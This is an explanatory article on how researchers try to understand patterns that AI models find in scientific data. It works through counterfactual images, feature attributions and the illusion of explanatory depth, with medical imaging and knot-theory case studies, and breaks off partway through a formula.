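# Explaining scientific patterns found by AI: counterfactual, visual and mechanistic explanations and the limits of human understanding

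## What it means to understand a pattern found by a model

Models trained on scientific data can learn patterns that no person has described. When such a model predicts well, researchers know that the data contain some pattern, but they cannot identify it from the model's output, which is usually just a label or a probability. They therefore try to learn the pattern using explanation methods, which provide information about how a model gets from its input to its output. The field that develops these methods is called explainable AI or interpretability.

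*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang et al., 2023), for example, studied a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that predicts from a photograph of the outside of the eye whether a person has elevated HbA1c. HbA1c is a blood measure that reflects average sugar levels over the past few months. Doctors use it to diagnose diabetes but are not trained to detect it from the eye. To find out what the classifier was using, Lang and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw photographs with the predicted attribute strengthened or weakened. A panel of engineers, social scientists and clinical specialists then used the redrawn pictures to propose hypotheses about the signal. The team did the same for eight prediction tasks across three kinds of image, including some "positive controls" for which doctors already know the visible signs.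 It offered the panel's hypotheses as subjects for further research, not as findings about disease.

Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) describes another such model, Percival, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of CT scans and picks up signs of disease and future risk unrelated to the reason a doctor ordered the scan.

### The model and the phenomenon

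A specialist who studies the redrawn eyes might come to understand the model, meaning which properties of a photograph change the classifier's output. Or the specialist might come to understand the phenomenon that the data come from, which here is what raised blood sugar does to an eye. An engineer can know exactly which pixels affect the classifier's output without having learned anything about diabetes.

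The redrawn picture can help us understand the disease only if two conditions hold. The explanation has to describe the model accurately, which researchers call faithfulness. The model also has to track the disease itself, not something that merely accompanies it in the data.

Suppose the photographs redrawn for higher HbA1c all show redder vessels in the white of the eye. The redness would not explain the classifier's output if it came only from the generator. This could happen if redness goes together with some other change in the generator's training photographs, the classifier responds only to that other change, and the generator cannot draw one without the other. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises this problem for generated images in general. It can be hard to tell whether such a picture reflects the classifier's decision boundary (the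 line between inputs that get different outputs), the generator's built-in assumptions about images, or an accident of the optimization. The paper's proposed method builds the altered image from the classifier alone, without a generator.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead about the phenomenon. The classifier may really respond to redness, but the redness may come from the lighting at a diabetes clinic that supplied most of the high-HbA1c photographs. A doctor who trusts the explanation would then mistake an effect of the lighting for a sign of high HbA1c. Even a correlation that holds up elsewhere doesn't establish causation. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of medical uses of generative AI, lists among the limits of Lang and colleagues' method that they did not design it to infer causality, and that real-world biases and socio-cultural factors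 can complicate interpreting its results.

Researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model using the model alone, for instance by editing the vessels in a photograph and seeing whether the output changes. To check whether the model tracks the phenomenon, they need new data from other clinics and cameras, and eventually from physiology. Until they have done that work, "redder vessels" is only a hypothesis about the phenomenon. There is also a theoretical argument that even a faithful explanation of a model that tracks the phenomenon does not amount to knowledge of the phenomenon.

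People easily mistake one kind of understanding for the other. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists nine overlapping ways in which scientists overrate their understanding. One is believing that you know the cause of something because a model predicts it well. Another is understanding something other than the goal, as when a researcher who knows the anatomy of the hippocampus takes this for knowledge of how memories form. The paper also retells a story about Isaac Newton, whom a correspondent asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer but then gave a wrong verbal reason for it, since the same reasoning gives wrong answers to slight variants of the problem. He made this mistake about a calculation he had done himself, whereas most users of a neural network have not done the calculations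 behind its output.

### Three families of explanation

A counterfactual explanation is an input changed as little as possible to make the model give a different output. The redrawn eye photographs are examples. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of explanation methods for brain scans, recommends counterfactuals as a source of hypotheses about disease. It identifies realism as their main difficulty, because the altered input should still look like something that could occur.

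A feature attribution is a score for how much one input feature (a measured quantity, such as a pixel or a gene's activity) contributed to a model's output. A heat map, also called a saliency map, displays these scores over an image. A bright patch over the white of the eye shows a doctor where to look, but not whether color, vessel width or glare made the difference. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that this ambiguity may lead viewers prone to confirmation bias to overestimate the model.

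Mechanistic decomposition breaks a model's internal activity into parts and traces how they produce the output. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the activity using a few active features out of many. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one kind of input, but they still have to work out which kind.

### Measuring understanding

To judge whether an explanation helped, we need a way to tell whether a person understands. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability and not an experience. On this view, someone who understands something knows what depends on what, and so can answer questions about what would happen if things were different. People demonstrate this ability by controlling something, predicting it, or explaining it to others. They can also have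 it to different degrees. Other things being equal, a mechanic who can repair more kinds of breakdown understands the engine better.

Besides the ability, people have a feeling that they understand, which Ylikoski calls the sense of understanding. People use it to judge when they know enough to stop searching, and the pleasure of it keeps them curious. But it is only an indicator, and people can feel that they understand when they don't, or lack the feeling when they do.

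Researchers can use four main measures to test explanations of AI models. Three of them record demonstrated understanding, which is what people can do when tested. In forward simulation, a person looks at an input and predicts the model's output. Researchers can also ask the person to state the rule in words, or to use the pattern to judge new photographs without the model's help. The fourth measure, self-rating, records perceived understanding by asking people to rate their own understanding on a scale.

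The measures can disagree, partly because they test understanding of different things. Experimenters score forward simulation against the model's outputs, including its mistakes. If glare misleads the classifier, someone who understands the classifier will predict its wrong answer, even though an expert on eyes would disagree with that answer. When a model is usually right, an expert can also score well by giving the right answer, without knowing anything about how the model works.

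Ylikoski points out that people may predict or handle something well without being able to say how, and that this is not enough in science, because scientists have to state the principles explicitly. The reverse also seems possible with images, since a doctor could recite "redder vessels" and still fail to spot the difference in the next photograph.

Self-rating is the cheapest of the four measures. It is also the one with the longest record of trouble.

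### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they can show. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the effect, describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper or a can opener. Then they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. According to Ylikoski, they re-rated their initial knowledge after each step.

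The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were surprised at how little they knew. General overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result, because people judged their knowledge much more accurately when Rozenblit and Keil asked about film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, and each has a fairly direct counterpart in the use of AI explanations.

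- People confuse what they have in their heads with what they can read off an object in front of them. A bicycle in view supplies relations that its owner could not reproduce from memory, and a heat map on a screen may do the same.
- They confuse levels of analysis. Having grasped what the brakes of a car do, they feel that they also know how the brake lines and pads do it.
- Explanations have no clear end point. Someone who has forgotten a capital city knows that a name is missing, whereas someone explaining a zipper has no such blank to notice.
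- People seldom produce explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from.

The effect has held up. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites reports of it in experts as well as novices. Its interpretation is more open to dispute. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that the opening question was ambiguous. Asked how well they understand a zipper, people might rate their knowledge of what it does, and only later discover that the experimenter wanted to know how the parts interact. So they told some of their 83 students to rate the physical and mechanical workings specifically. The drop shrank considerably for the zipper and disappeared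 for a manual air pump. (The pooled analysis treats each student's two devices as separate observations, which makes it look more precise than it is.)

In the same experiment, students' explanations stayed shallow even when they compared a device with similar ones, and the comparison made the illusion larger. The researchers had expected the comparison to draw out knowledge that the explanations hadn't revealed, but the students didn't have that knowledge. The better instructions made people more aware of the gap.

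*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes the underlying confusion as people answering an easier question than the one they face. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works generally wants to know how to pair it with a phone. Wording therefore matters a great deal when measuring perceived understanding of an AI model, because "I understand this model" can mean that one knows what it is for, can read its heat maps, or can predict what it will do with the next photograph. Experimenters have since looked for the same illusion in users of AI explanations.

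### Illusions in scientific work

Rozenblit and Keil's participants were not scientists at work, but Ylikoski doubts that scientific training protects against the effect, and offers four reasons as hypotheses, not results. Scientists think with the same minds as everyone else. Journals give them detailed instructions for reporting data and methods but hardly any for presenting explanations, which often end up vague or implicit in the discussion section. At the edge of a field, scientists have no expert answer to check their own against. And because they divide up their work, they have to judge the understanding of colleagues in specialties they know only superficially, where their own sense of understanding is no guide.

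In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) extend this worry to AI. They sort the proposed uses of AI in science into four roles: the Oracle digests the literature, the Surrogate stands in for data that are hard to collect, the Quant analyzes datasets too large or complex for people, and the Arbiter evaluates papers and grants. A model that finds an undescribed pattern is a Quant. For this role, they mention the hope that AI will discover features that predict well but are inaccessible to human minds, and the proposal that AI produce simplified explanations of models too complex to follow. People always extend their understanding by relying on others they trust, and Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who start to treat AI tools as trusted partners in this way become vulnerable to three illusions.

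Scientists who use AI tools can fall under the illusion of explanatory depth and two related illusions. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are exploring all the testable hypotheses when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. For example, a laboratory that works from eye photographs will tend to think of causes that show up in photographs. Under the illusion of objectivity, scientists believe that an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, although it reflects those of its training data and its developers. In the eye example, somebody chose the hospitals, the patients and the cutoff for "elevated".

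This argument comes from a literature review, not an experiment, and some parts have more support than others. Psychologists have measured the illusion of explanatory depth many times, though mostly with household devices. Messeri and Crockett offer a plausible mechanism for the illusions of exploratory breadth and objectivity, but no comparable measurements. They also say they do not oppose all use of AI in research.

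Researchers disagree about how widely this diagnosis applies. Shiffrin and colleagues, including Keil, argue that scientists most often believe they understand more than they do, and they support this with worked examples, including one as basic as linear regression. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, agrees that scientific explanations are always incomplete but asks whether this means that scientists generally suffer from illusions. A scientist who regards every explanation as provisional is aware of its limits, and Heck recommends preregistration and formal modeling to expose where that awareness fails. Heck's point seems right as far as it goes. Incomplete understanding is an illusion only when people believe they understand more than they can show, and finding out whether scientists do would require a test like Rozenblit and Keil's with scientists as participants.

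### Verified and understood findings

The same gap can arise for a whole community: science could end up with theories that predict accurately but that no one understands. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares this prospect to chess, where grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine prefers a move but trust the move because the engine wins.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, October 2026) proposes two labels for scientific findings. A finding is verified when someone has checked it by methods the community accepts, such as independent replication or a formal proof checker. It is understood when, in addition, members of the community can explain, defend and contest it, and have kept the skills to continue doing so. No single scientist has to understand the whole finding, but people who can be questioned must understand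 it between them. A machine-checked proof that no mathematician can follow is verified but not understood. General anesthesia was in a similar position for more than a century, and lithium treatment still is. Trials show that both work, but doctors have used them without a full account of the mechanism.

Heidari and Mohseni would still publish findings that nobody understands. They ask that a paper reporting a result found by AI state whether any human can explain why it holds, and that researchers disclose when a later argument depends on a result nobody understands. They think researchers should first try to explain findings that would cause serious harm if they failed, or that many other findings depend on.

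The labels separate two claims about the eye photographs that are easy to confuse. If the classifier performs well on patients from new hospitals, then "these photographs carry information about HbA1c" is a verified finding, even if nobody can say what the information is. Any doctor can explain and argue about the invented hypothesis from above, "high blood sugar reddens the vessels", but nobody has checked it. It therefore counts as neither verified nor understood, since Heidari and Mohseni reserve "understood" for findings that have already been verified.

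## Case reports of discovery from counterfactual images

Researchers have used counterfactual images to look for unknown signs of disease in photographs of the eye, chest X-rays and slides of tumor tissue. Their methods differ in detail, but all search for the image closest to the original that gets a different output from the model.

### The search for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote this search as a formula. Call the original input x, the model f and the desired output y′. The counterfactual is the input x′ that minimizes

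λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the model's output for x′ moves away from the desired output, y′. The second, d, is the distance between x′ and the original. λ sets how heavily missing y′ is penalized. In practice, a computer solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

Suppose a model combines two measurements, a and b, into the score 0.6a + 0.4b and classifies a patient as ill if the score is at least 5. A patient with a = 4 and b = 4 scores 4. Let d be the squared Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the patient's measurements and x′. With λ = 1, the penalty for missing the target is small, and the best x′ scores only 4.34. With λ = 100, it scores 4.98. As λ keeps growing, the best x′ approaches about (5.15, 4.77). Both measurements increase, but a increases more because it has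 the larger weight in the score.

Now suppose d is the sum of the absolute changes. Changing only a then gives the smallest d, because each unit added to a raises the score the most. The solution raises a by 1.67 and leaves b at 4.

So the same model and patient yield two correct explanations, "both measurements would have to be higher" and "a would have to be higher". Someone who saw only the second might conclude that b doesn't matter. Wachter and colleagues warn that when a counterfactual leaves a variable unchanged, this is not evidence that the variable has no effect on the model's output.

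The choice of distance mattered as much for a small neural network that the researchers trained to predict law students' first-year grades. The network predicted a below-average result for a student with a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the student needed an exam score of 20.6 and an impossible grade average of 8.4 to reach an average prediction. Squared distance treats that change in grade average as small because grade averages span only a few points. When the researchers instead divided each change by the typical spread of that variable and added up the absolute values, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose to 34.9.

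### Why images need a generator

A photograph contains far more numbers than a student record, so a search for a counterfactual can flip the classifier's output by changing many pixels by amounts too small to see. People who attack image classifiers make such changes deliberately and call them adversarial perturbations. Wachter and colleagues regard these as counterfactuals. Their informal explanation is that the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images. A doctor who compared it with the original would learn nothing, because the two look the same.

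The search therefore has to stay among images that could be real photographs. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* that a classifier can't ensure this by itself. Earlier researchers had tried classifiers made robust to adversarial perturbations, but when they used these to make a diseased retina look healthy, the resulting images had unnatural blood vessels over the damage.

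Most methods add a generative model, which has learned to produce images like those in its training data. Some use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Others use a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into an image step by step.

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, the method used to redraw the eye photographs. The 2023 medical imaging study added the expert panel. The method has four steps.

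1. Researchers train a classifier and test it on images it has not seen. If it predicts poorly, there may be no pattern to explain.
2. They train a GAN on the same images under the classifier's guidance. An encoder compresses each photograph into a list of numbers, and the generator redraws the photograph from this list and the classifier's output. Training penalizes the generator if the copy looks different from the original, and also if the classifier gives the copy a different output.
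3. A computer then searches the generator's "style coordinates", internal settings that each tend to control one visual property, such as the size of a cat's pupils. It shifts one coordinate at a time, redraws many photographs and records how far the classifier's output moves. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the photographs which that coordinate explains, and repeats the search on the rest.
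4. Experts look at photographs redrawn with one of these attributes changed, describe the change and suggest why it might help the classifier.

Using the classifier in step 2 was essential for medical images. For a classifier of retinal photographs, changing up to ten attributes flipped the output for every test image. An ordinary generator, trained without the classifier, produced only healthy retinas, so changing its attributes flipped the output for none of the test images. Even with the classifier's guidance, though, changing ten attributes flipped a cat-and-dog classifier's output for only 25% of images.

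*Explaining in Style* also reports a test in which people watched animations of the attributes and picked out the ones that showed the same change. They chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time. This shows that people can tell the attributes apart, but not that they can predict the classifier's output. The four classifiers in the test dealt with faces, leaves, and cats and dogs, and none was medical.

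### Diabetic macular edema

*Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2020) is the earliest of the medical cases and didn't use StylEx. It studied diabetic macular edema, a thickening of the central retina that can cause blindness. Doctors can diagnose the condition reliably from a three-dimensional scan, but scans are expensive, so they usually screen for it by looking for hard exudates (yellow deposits of fat) in an ordinary photograph of the retina. Exudates are a poor substitute for measuring the retina's thickness, since many patients have exudates without thickening or the reverse.

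Previous researchers had trained the same kind of network on the same photographs with two sets of labels. The network reached an AUROC of 0.74 with labels from experts who looked at the photographs, and 0.85 with labels from the scans. (AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The photographs therefore contained information about the disease that the experts had not been using.

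Narayanaswamy and colleagues looked for it in 7,072 photographs, each paired with a scan. They first trained networks on photographs cropped to circles of different sizes and found that most of the information came from the area around the fovea, the small pit at the center of the retina. Heat maps highlighted the same area for the network trained on scan labels, and the exudates for the other network. But neither the cropping nor the heat maps showed what was different about the area.

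The researchers then trained a CycleGAN, which has two generators. One redraws diseased retinas as healthy, the other redraws healthy retinas as diseased, and a photograph that passes through both must come back almost unchanged. The researchers applied each generator up to four times in a row to make faint changes visible. The generators consistently added or removed hard exudates, a sign doctors already knew. They also consistently made the fovea brighter in diseased retinas and darker in healthy ones, which was reported as a new finding. The researchers judged this themselves by looking at the redrawn images.

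This study stands out for its follow-up, in which the researchers calculated the average red, green and blue values in ten concentric circles around the fovea in the real photographs. They gave these averages to simple classifiers, with and without information on whether exudates were present.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exudates present or absent | 0.74 |
| Average colors around the fovea | 0.76 |
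| Both | 0.82 |
| Whole cropped photograph (the original type of network) | 0.85 |

Exudates alone did about as well as the network trained on the experts' labels. Adding the colors closed roughly three quarters of the gap to the full network. Since the colors came from real photographs, this information can't be an artifact of the generator.

The result leaves some room for doubt. The scores come from images the researchers used for tuning, not from their separate test set. The thirty color averages can also reflect more than the fovea's brightness, such as the overall tint of the photograph or exudates near the center. A simple classifier that nearly matches a network's performance may also do so in a different way. The researchers believe the darkening in healthy retinas accentuates the natural dip of the fovea. This would fit a disease that thickens the surrounding area, but they didn't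 test the idea against the scans.

### Eight predictions from three kinds of medical image

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* applied StylEx more widely, to external eye photographs from 49,025 patients in Los Angeles, retinal photographs from 62,631 people in the United Kingdom, and chest X-rays from collections in India and the United States. The table lists the main attributes and how the panel interpreted them.

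| Prediction (AUROC) | Change that raises it | Panel's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract (0.87) | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the eye | Known |
| Low hemoglobin (0.79) | Fainter vessels in the white of the eye | Known |
| | Thicker eyeliner | Likely confounder |
| HbA1c of 9% or more (0.70) | Paler eyelid margins | New |
| | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Likely effect of patient selection |
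| Smoking (0.71) | Wider retinal veins | Known |
| High blood pressure (0.78) | Narrower retinal arteries | Known |
| Male sex (0.94) | More visible vessels behind the retina | New, and contrary to earlier research |
| Abnormal chest X-ray (0.97) | Larger left side of the heart; wider center of the chest | Known |
| | Different exposure | Likely confounder |
| Black race, from a chest X-ray (0.96) | More conspicuous bones | Unresolved |
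| | Smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | Likely confounders |

The known signs are reassuring because the method found them without being programmed to look for them. For example, earlier research had linked smoking to the width of retinal veins, which doctors don't use to define smoking.

Eyeliner was a confounder for low hemoglobin, which is common in women of reproductive age, and the classifier's prediction of female sex also rose with the eyeliner. The ring around the cornea puzzled the panel because it becomes more common with age and HbA1c also rises with age, so a thicker ring should have gone with higher HbA1c. The panel attributed this to the source of the photographs, a screening program that refers its sickest patients elsewhere and so keeps a healthier group of older patients.

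The actual finding in the HbA1c example was paler eyelid margins (the redder vessels used earlier were invented). The panel suggested that the pallor might reflect disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, which is more common in people with diabetes, but also listed medications, irritants and makeup as possible explanations. The evidence for this attribute is weaker than for most of the others. Lang and colleagues wanted classifiers with an AUROC above about 0.8, to be sure there was something to explain, but four of the eight fell short, and the HbA1c classifier scored lowest.

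The panel's judgments deserve some caution because it had only one clinical specialist for the eye images and one for the X-rays, and six of the paper's authors took part in it. Nobody outside the project classified the attributes without knowing what the others thought. The experts also couldn't always describe a change, even when the animation showed it clearly. The paper describes one attribute in opposite ways. The results link abnormal X-rays to overexposure and darker images, but the abstract and discussion link them to underexposure. The team didn't test the panel's hypotheses on new patients.

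### Cancer pathology

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues built a tool called MoPaDi, described in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (June 2026). It works on small square tiles cut from digital slides of stained tumor tissue. An encoder turns each tile into 512 numbers, which a classifier uses to make its prediction. MoPaDi shifts these numbers in the direction that most increases the score for the other class, and a diffusion model redraws the tile from the shifted numbers. Increasing the shift gradually produces a series of images that change from one class to the other.

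The main test concerned microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer. This instability is a sign that the tumor can't repair certain errors in its DNA. Laboratories test for it directly, but classifiers can partly predict it from how the tissue looks. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73. It reached 0.67 on 105 patients from another collection, whose tissue had been frozen instead of preserved in paraffin.

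When MoPaDi shifted tiles toward high instability, the glands lost their structure, the cells formed solid sheets, and mucus and immune cells increased. These were all known features of such tumors. Three pathologists judged 52 sequences by ticking features on a prepared checklist, separately for the original and the redrawn tile. The checklist was good for confirming known features but had no place to record unexpected ones. The results count a feature as present if even one pathologist ticked it. For breast and liver cancer, two raters instead described the changes in their own words, and they too mostly noted recognized differences between the tumor types.

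The tool did expose a possible confounder, because many of the redrawn tiles changed color in ways that reflected the staining at particular hospitals. To measure this effect, the researchers made hybrid images with the tissue structure of one tile and the stain of the other. The classifier's raw score for high instability rose by a median of 8.9, of which they attributed 7.4 to structure and 1.1 to stain. (The medians need not add up.) The split is approximate, since no method separates stain from structure perfectly, but it suggests that staining played a minor part.

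Three other classifiers, built on different image encoders, also shifted their predictions in the intended direction when given the redrawn tiles. The image changes are therefore unlikely to exploit a quirk of one network. However, the researchers trained all three on the same patients as the original classifier, so any bias in that sample could affect all four.

Žigutytė and colleagues treat the images of instability as hypotheses and as an audit of a mediocre classifier, and don't claim to have discovered new biology. The review *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* (2026) makes the same distinction for tissue images in general. If a generator redraws the tumor of a patient who didn't respond to treatment so that it resembles a responder's, the changes may suggest which cells to study, but they can't show whether a treatment would help the patient. Showing that requires a defined intervention,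 a known order of events and control of confounding.

### The generator's own habits

When MoPaDi redrew tumor tiles as healthy tissue, the thin membrane beneath the cells was occasionally incomplete. The researchers offer two explanations: the generator may be poor at fine detail, or the classifier may rely little on the membrane. We can't tell which is right from the image alone, and every method that explains a classifier with a generator has this problem.

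A realistic counterfactual image may not explain the classifier's decision, because a generator can draw a convincing sign of disease whether or not the classifier responds to it. Pathologists mistook 42% of MoPaDi's synthetic tiles for real ones, and experts couldn't tell the synthetic retinal photographs of Ilanchezian and colleagues from real photographs. This realism makes the images attractive for training doctors, a use that Ilanchezian and colleagues propose. But they also report that in earlier GAN images for a macular edema classifier, features of the new class began to appear before the classifier changed its decision. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) cites an argument for putting faithfulness to the model ahead of plausibility, and notes that a separately trained encoder can introduce biases unrelated to the classifier.

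Researchers disagree about whether to use the classifier when training the generator. StylEx trains the generator to preserve the classifier's output, so that it will draw the details the classifier uses. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) does something similar with a CycleGAN for lung images, and the classifier assigned about 95% of its images to a different class. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained their generators without the classifier, since using it might have allowed the generators to encode the class directly in the image.

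A generator trained to change the classifier's prediction might do so with a pattern too faint to see, like an adversarial perturbation, while also drawing a visible change that has no effect. Viewers would then credit the visible change. A generator trained without the classifier might draw differences that don't affect its predictions, or leave out the disease entirely, as the ordinary generator did with retinas. Narayanaswamy and colleagues guarded against this by running the redrawn images through a separate classifier, whose predictions moved further toward the opposite class with each repetition.

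*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes another check, retraining the classifier and counting how many of the counterfactuals also flip the new classifier's prediction. A faint pattern that depends on one network's exact weights should often fail this test. Eyeliner would probably pass, because a classifier retrained on the same photographs would learn the same association.

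*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, September 2026) takes a more radical approach and uses no generator. Suppose a classifier finds no tumor in a brain scan. The program looks up the most similar scan in which the classifier does find one. It has already covered parts of that second scan to identify a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the answer "tumor". It then places a small rectangle at the corresponding position on the first scan and changes the pixels inside it step by step toward the values in that set. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, the program tries a larger rectangle. Once the answer changes, the program smooths the edges.

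Kelly and colleagues compared this method with GANterfactual and MoPaDi on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They counted an attempt as a success only if the output flipped and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. At strict limits, their method did best, with success rates of 85% on the brain scans and 67% on the skin lesions. At looser limits, the generators flipped the output for more of the skin images, but often by replacing much of the picture. The GAN's images also resembled one another far more than the originals did, which Kelly and colleagues take as evidence that the GAN had learned a shortcut and was turning every image into much the same counterfactual. This directly supports the objection, although they trained both generators with default settings, and careful tuning might have improved them.

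Their method removes the generator's influence, but the result still depends on the collection of comparison scans, the distance measure, the shape of the patch and the smoothing. More importantly for discovery, the method doesn't try to produce a realistic image. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need one, since a change that looks nothing like disease but still flips the output reveals a fault in the classifier. But a specialist looking for an unknown sign of disease needs a change they can recognize in other patients, and a patch of altered pixels may not provide one. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

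*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) keeps the generator but leaves out the classifier, so a classifier's mistakes can't affect the result. The method compares two sets of images, such as those of patients and healthy people, separates the features they share from those particular to each set, and swaps only the particular ones. But the resulting images explain a difference between two datasets, not a model, and if one hospital supplied most of the patient images, its lighting would still count as a difference.

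Measuring real images is another way to avoid relying on the generator. *DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) applied a diffusion version of the StylEx idea to microscope images of cells treated with nocodazole, a drug known to scatter a cell structure called the Golgi apparatus. The redrawn cells showed the scattering. The researchers then measured the area of the structure in real cells and found that it differed between treated and untreated ones. This was a test on a known effect, not a discovery, but the same approach would work for an unknown one. For the paler eyelids, it would mean measuring the color of the eyelid margin in photographs of new patients without makeup, and comparing those who have high HbA1c with those who don't.

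## Case reports of discovery from feature attributions

With a counterfactual image, an expert has to work out what changed and describe it. Feature attributions can require less of this interpretation, because researchers have often already named the inputs, such as a blood value, a gene or a geometric measurement. Researchers score each input and look for a pattern among the highest-scoring ones.

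### Gradients and Shapley values

Researchers score input features in two main ways. One is the gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Gradients take little compute because the software that trains neural networks already calculates them. But each gradient only describes how the model behaves near one input. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, a review of models that read plant DNA, notes that gradients may be uninformative where the output has leveled off. For example, if a classifier already gives a photograph a probability of nearly 100% for cataract, a slightly cloudier lens will barely change its output. The cloudiness then scores near zero, even though the prediction depends on it.

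The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To score a feature, researchers add features to the model one at a time, record how much the output changes when they add the feature being scored, and average that change over every possible order.

Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two features, 10 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 50 with both.

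| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The two scores add up to 50, so they account for the whole output. But on their own, A and B contribute 10 and 20. The other 20 units appear only when both features are present, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two.

A second model outputs 20 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 50 with both. Its features don't interact, yet they also score 20 and 30. If A and B were genes, a biologist who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether switching off A would lower the output by 30, as in the first model, or by 20, as in the second.

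For a model f with n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what i then adds. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so researchers usually approximate the sum, most often with SHAP, a family of methods.

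Researchers also have to decide what "without a feature" means, since most networks can't run with an input missing. They usually compare the input with a reference. For *DFU-GCNet*, a classifier of diabetic foot ulcers, the reference is typically healthy skin. A different reference would give different scores. According to *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, scores can also change when a network is retrained from another random starting point, even if it predicts equally well, and importance may shift between features that occur together.

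Coloring each pixel of an image by its score produces a heat map. For DNA, a program can draw each letter at a height that matches its score. These pictures are easy to overinterpret. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, recommend attributions as a tool for scientific discovery but warn that not every map is a true explanation. Some heat maps hardly change when researchers randomize the network's weights, and theorems limit what attributions can establish.

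### A theorem about knots

The best-known discovery made with attributions is in pure mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same under such deformation.

Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot. For most knots this space is hyperbolic, meaning it has constant negative curvature, and its volume is one of these invariants. Other invariants come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and hyperbolic geometry.

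In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues looked for a relationship between a knot's geometric invariants and its signature. The team combined researchers at the AI company DeepMind with mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney. They trained a small neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On knots it had not seen, the network predicted the signature exactly 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. Some relationship between the invariants and the signature therefore had to exist.

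The team used gradients to find out which inputs the network relied on to predict the signature. For each input, they calculated how much a small change would affect the network's error, ignoring whether the error rose or fell, and averaged the result over all the knots. Three inputs had clearly higher averages than the rest, and this remained true when the team retrained the network ten times. A second network given only these three inputs predicted the signature as accurately as the first.

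All three inputs describe the parallelogram made by thickening the knot into a tube, cutting open the tube's surface and laying it flat. One side, the meridian, runs once around the tube, and the other, the longitude, runs along the knot. The longitude is a positive number λ. The meridian is a complex number μ, whose real and imaginary parts count as two inputs.

The gradients showed that these numbers mattered but not how they combined. The mathematicians worked that out themselves, by defining a new quantity called the natural slope:

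slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

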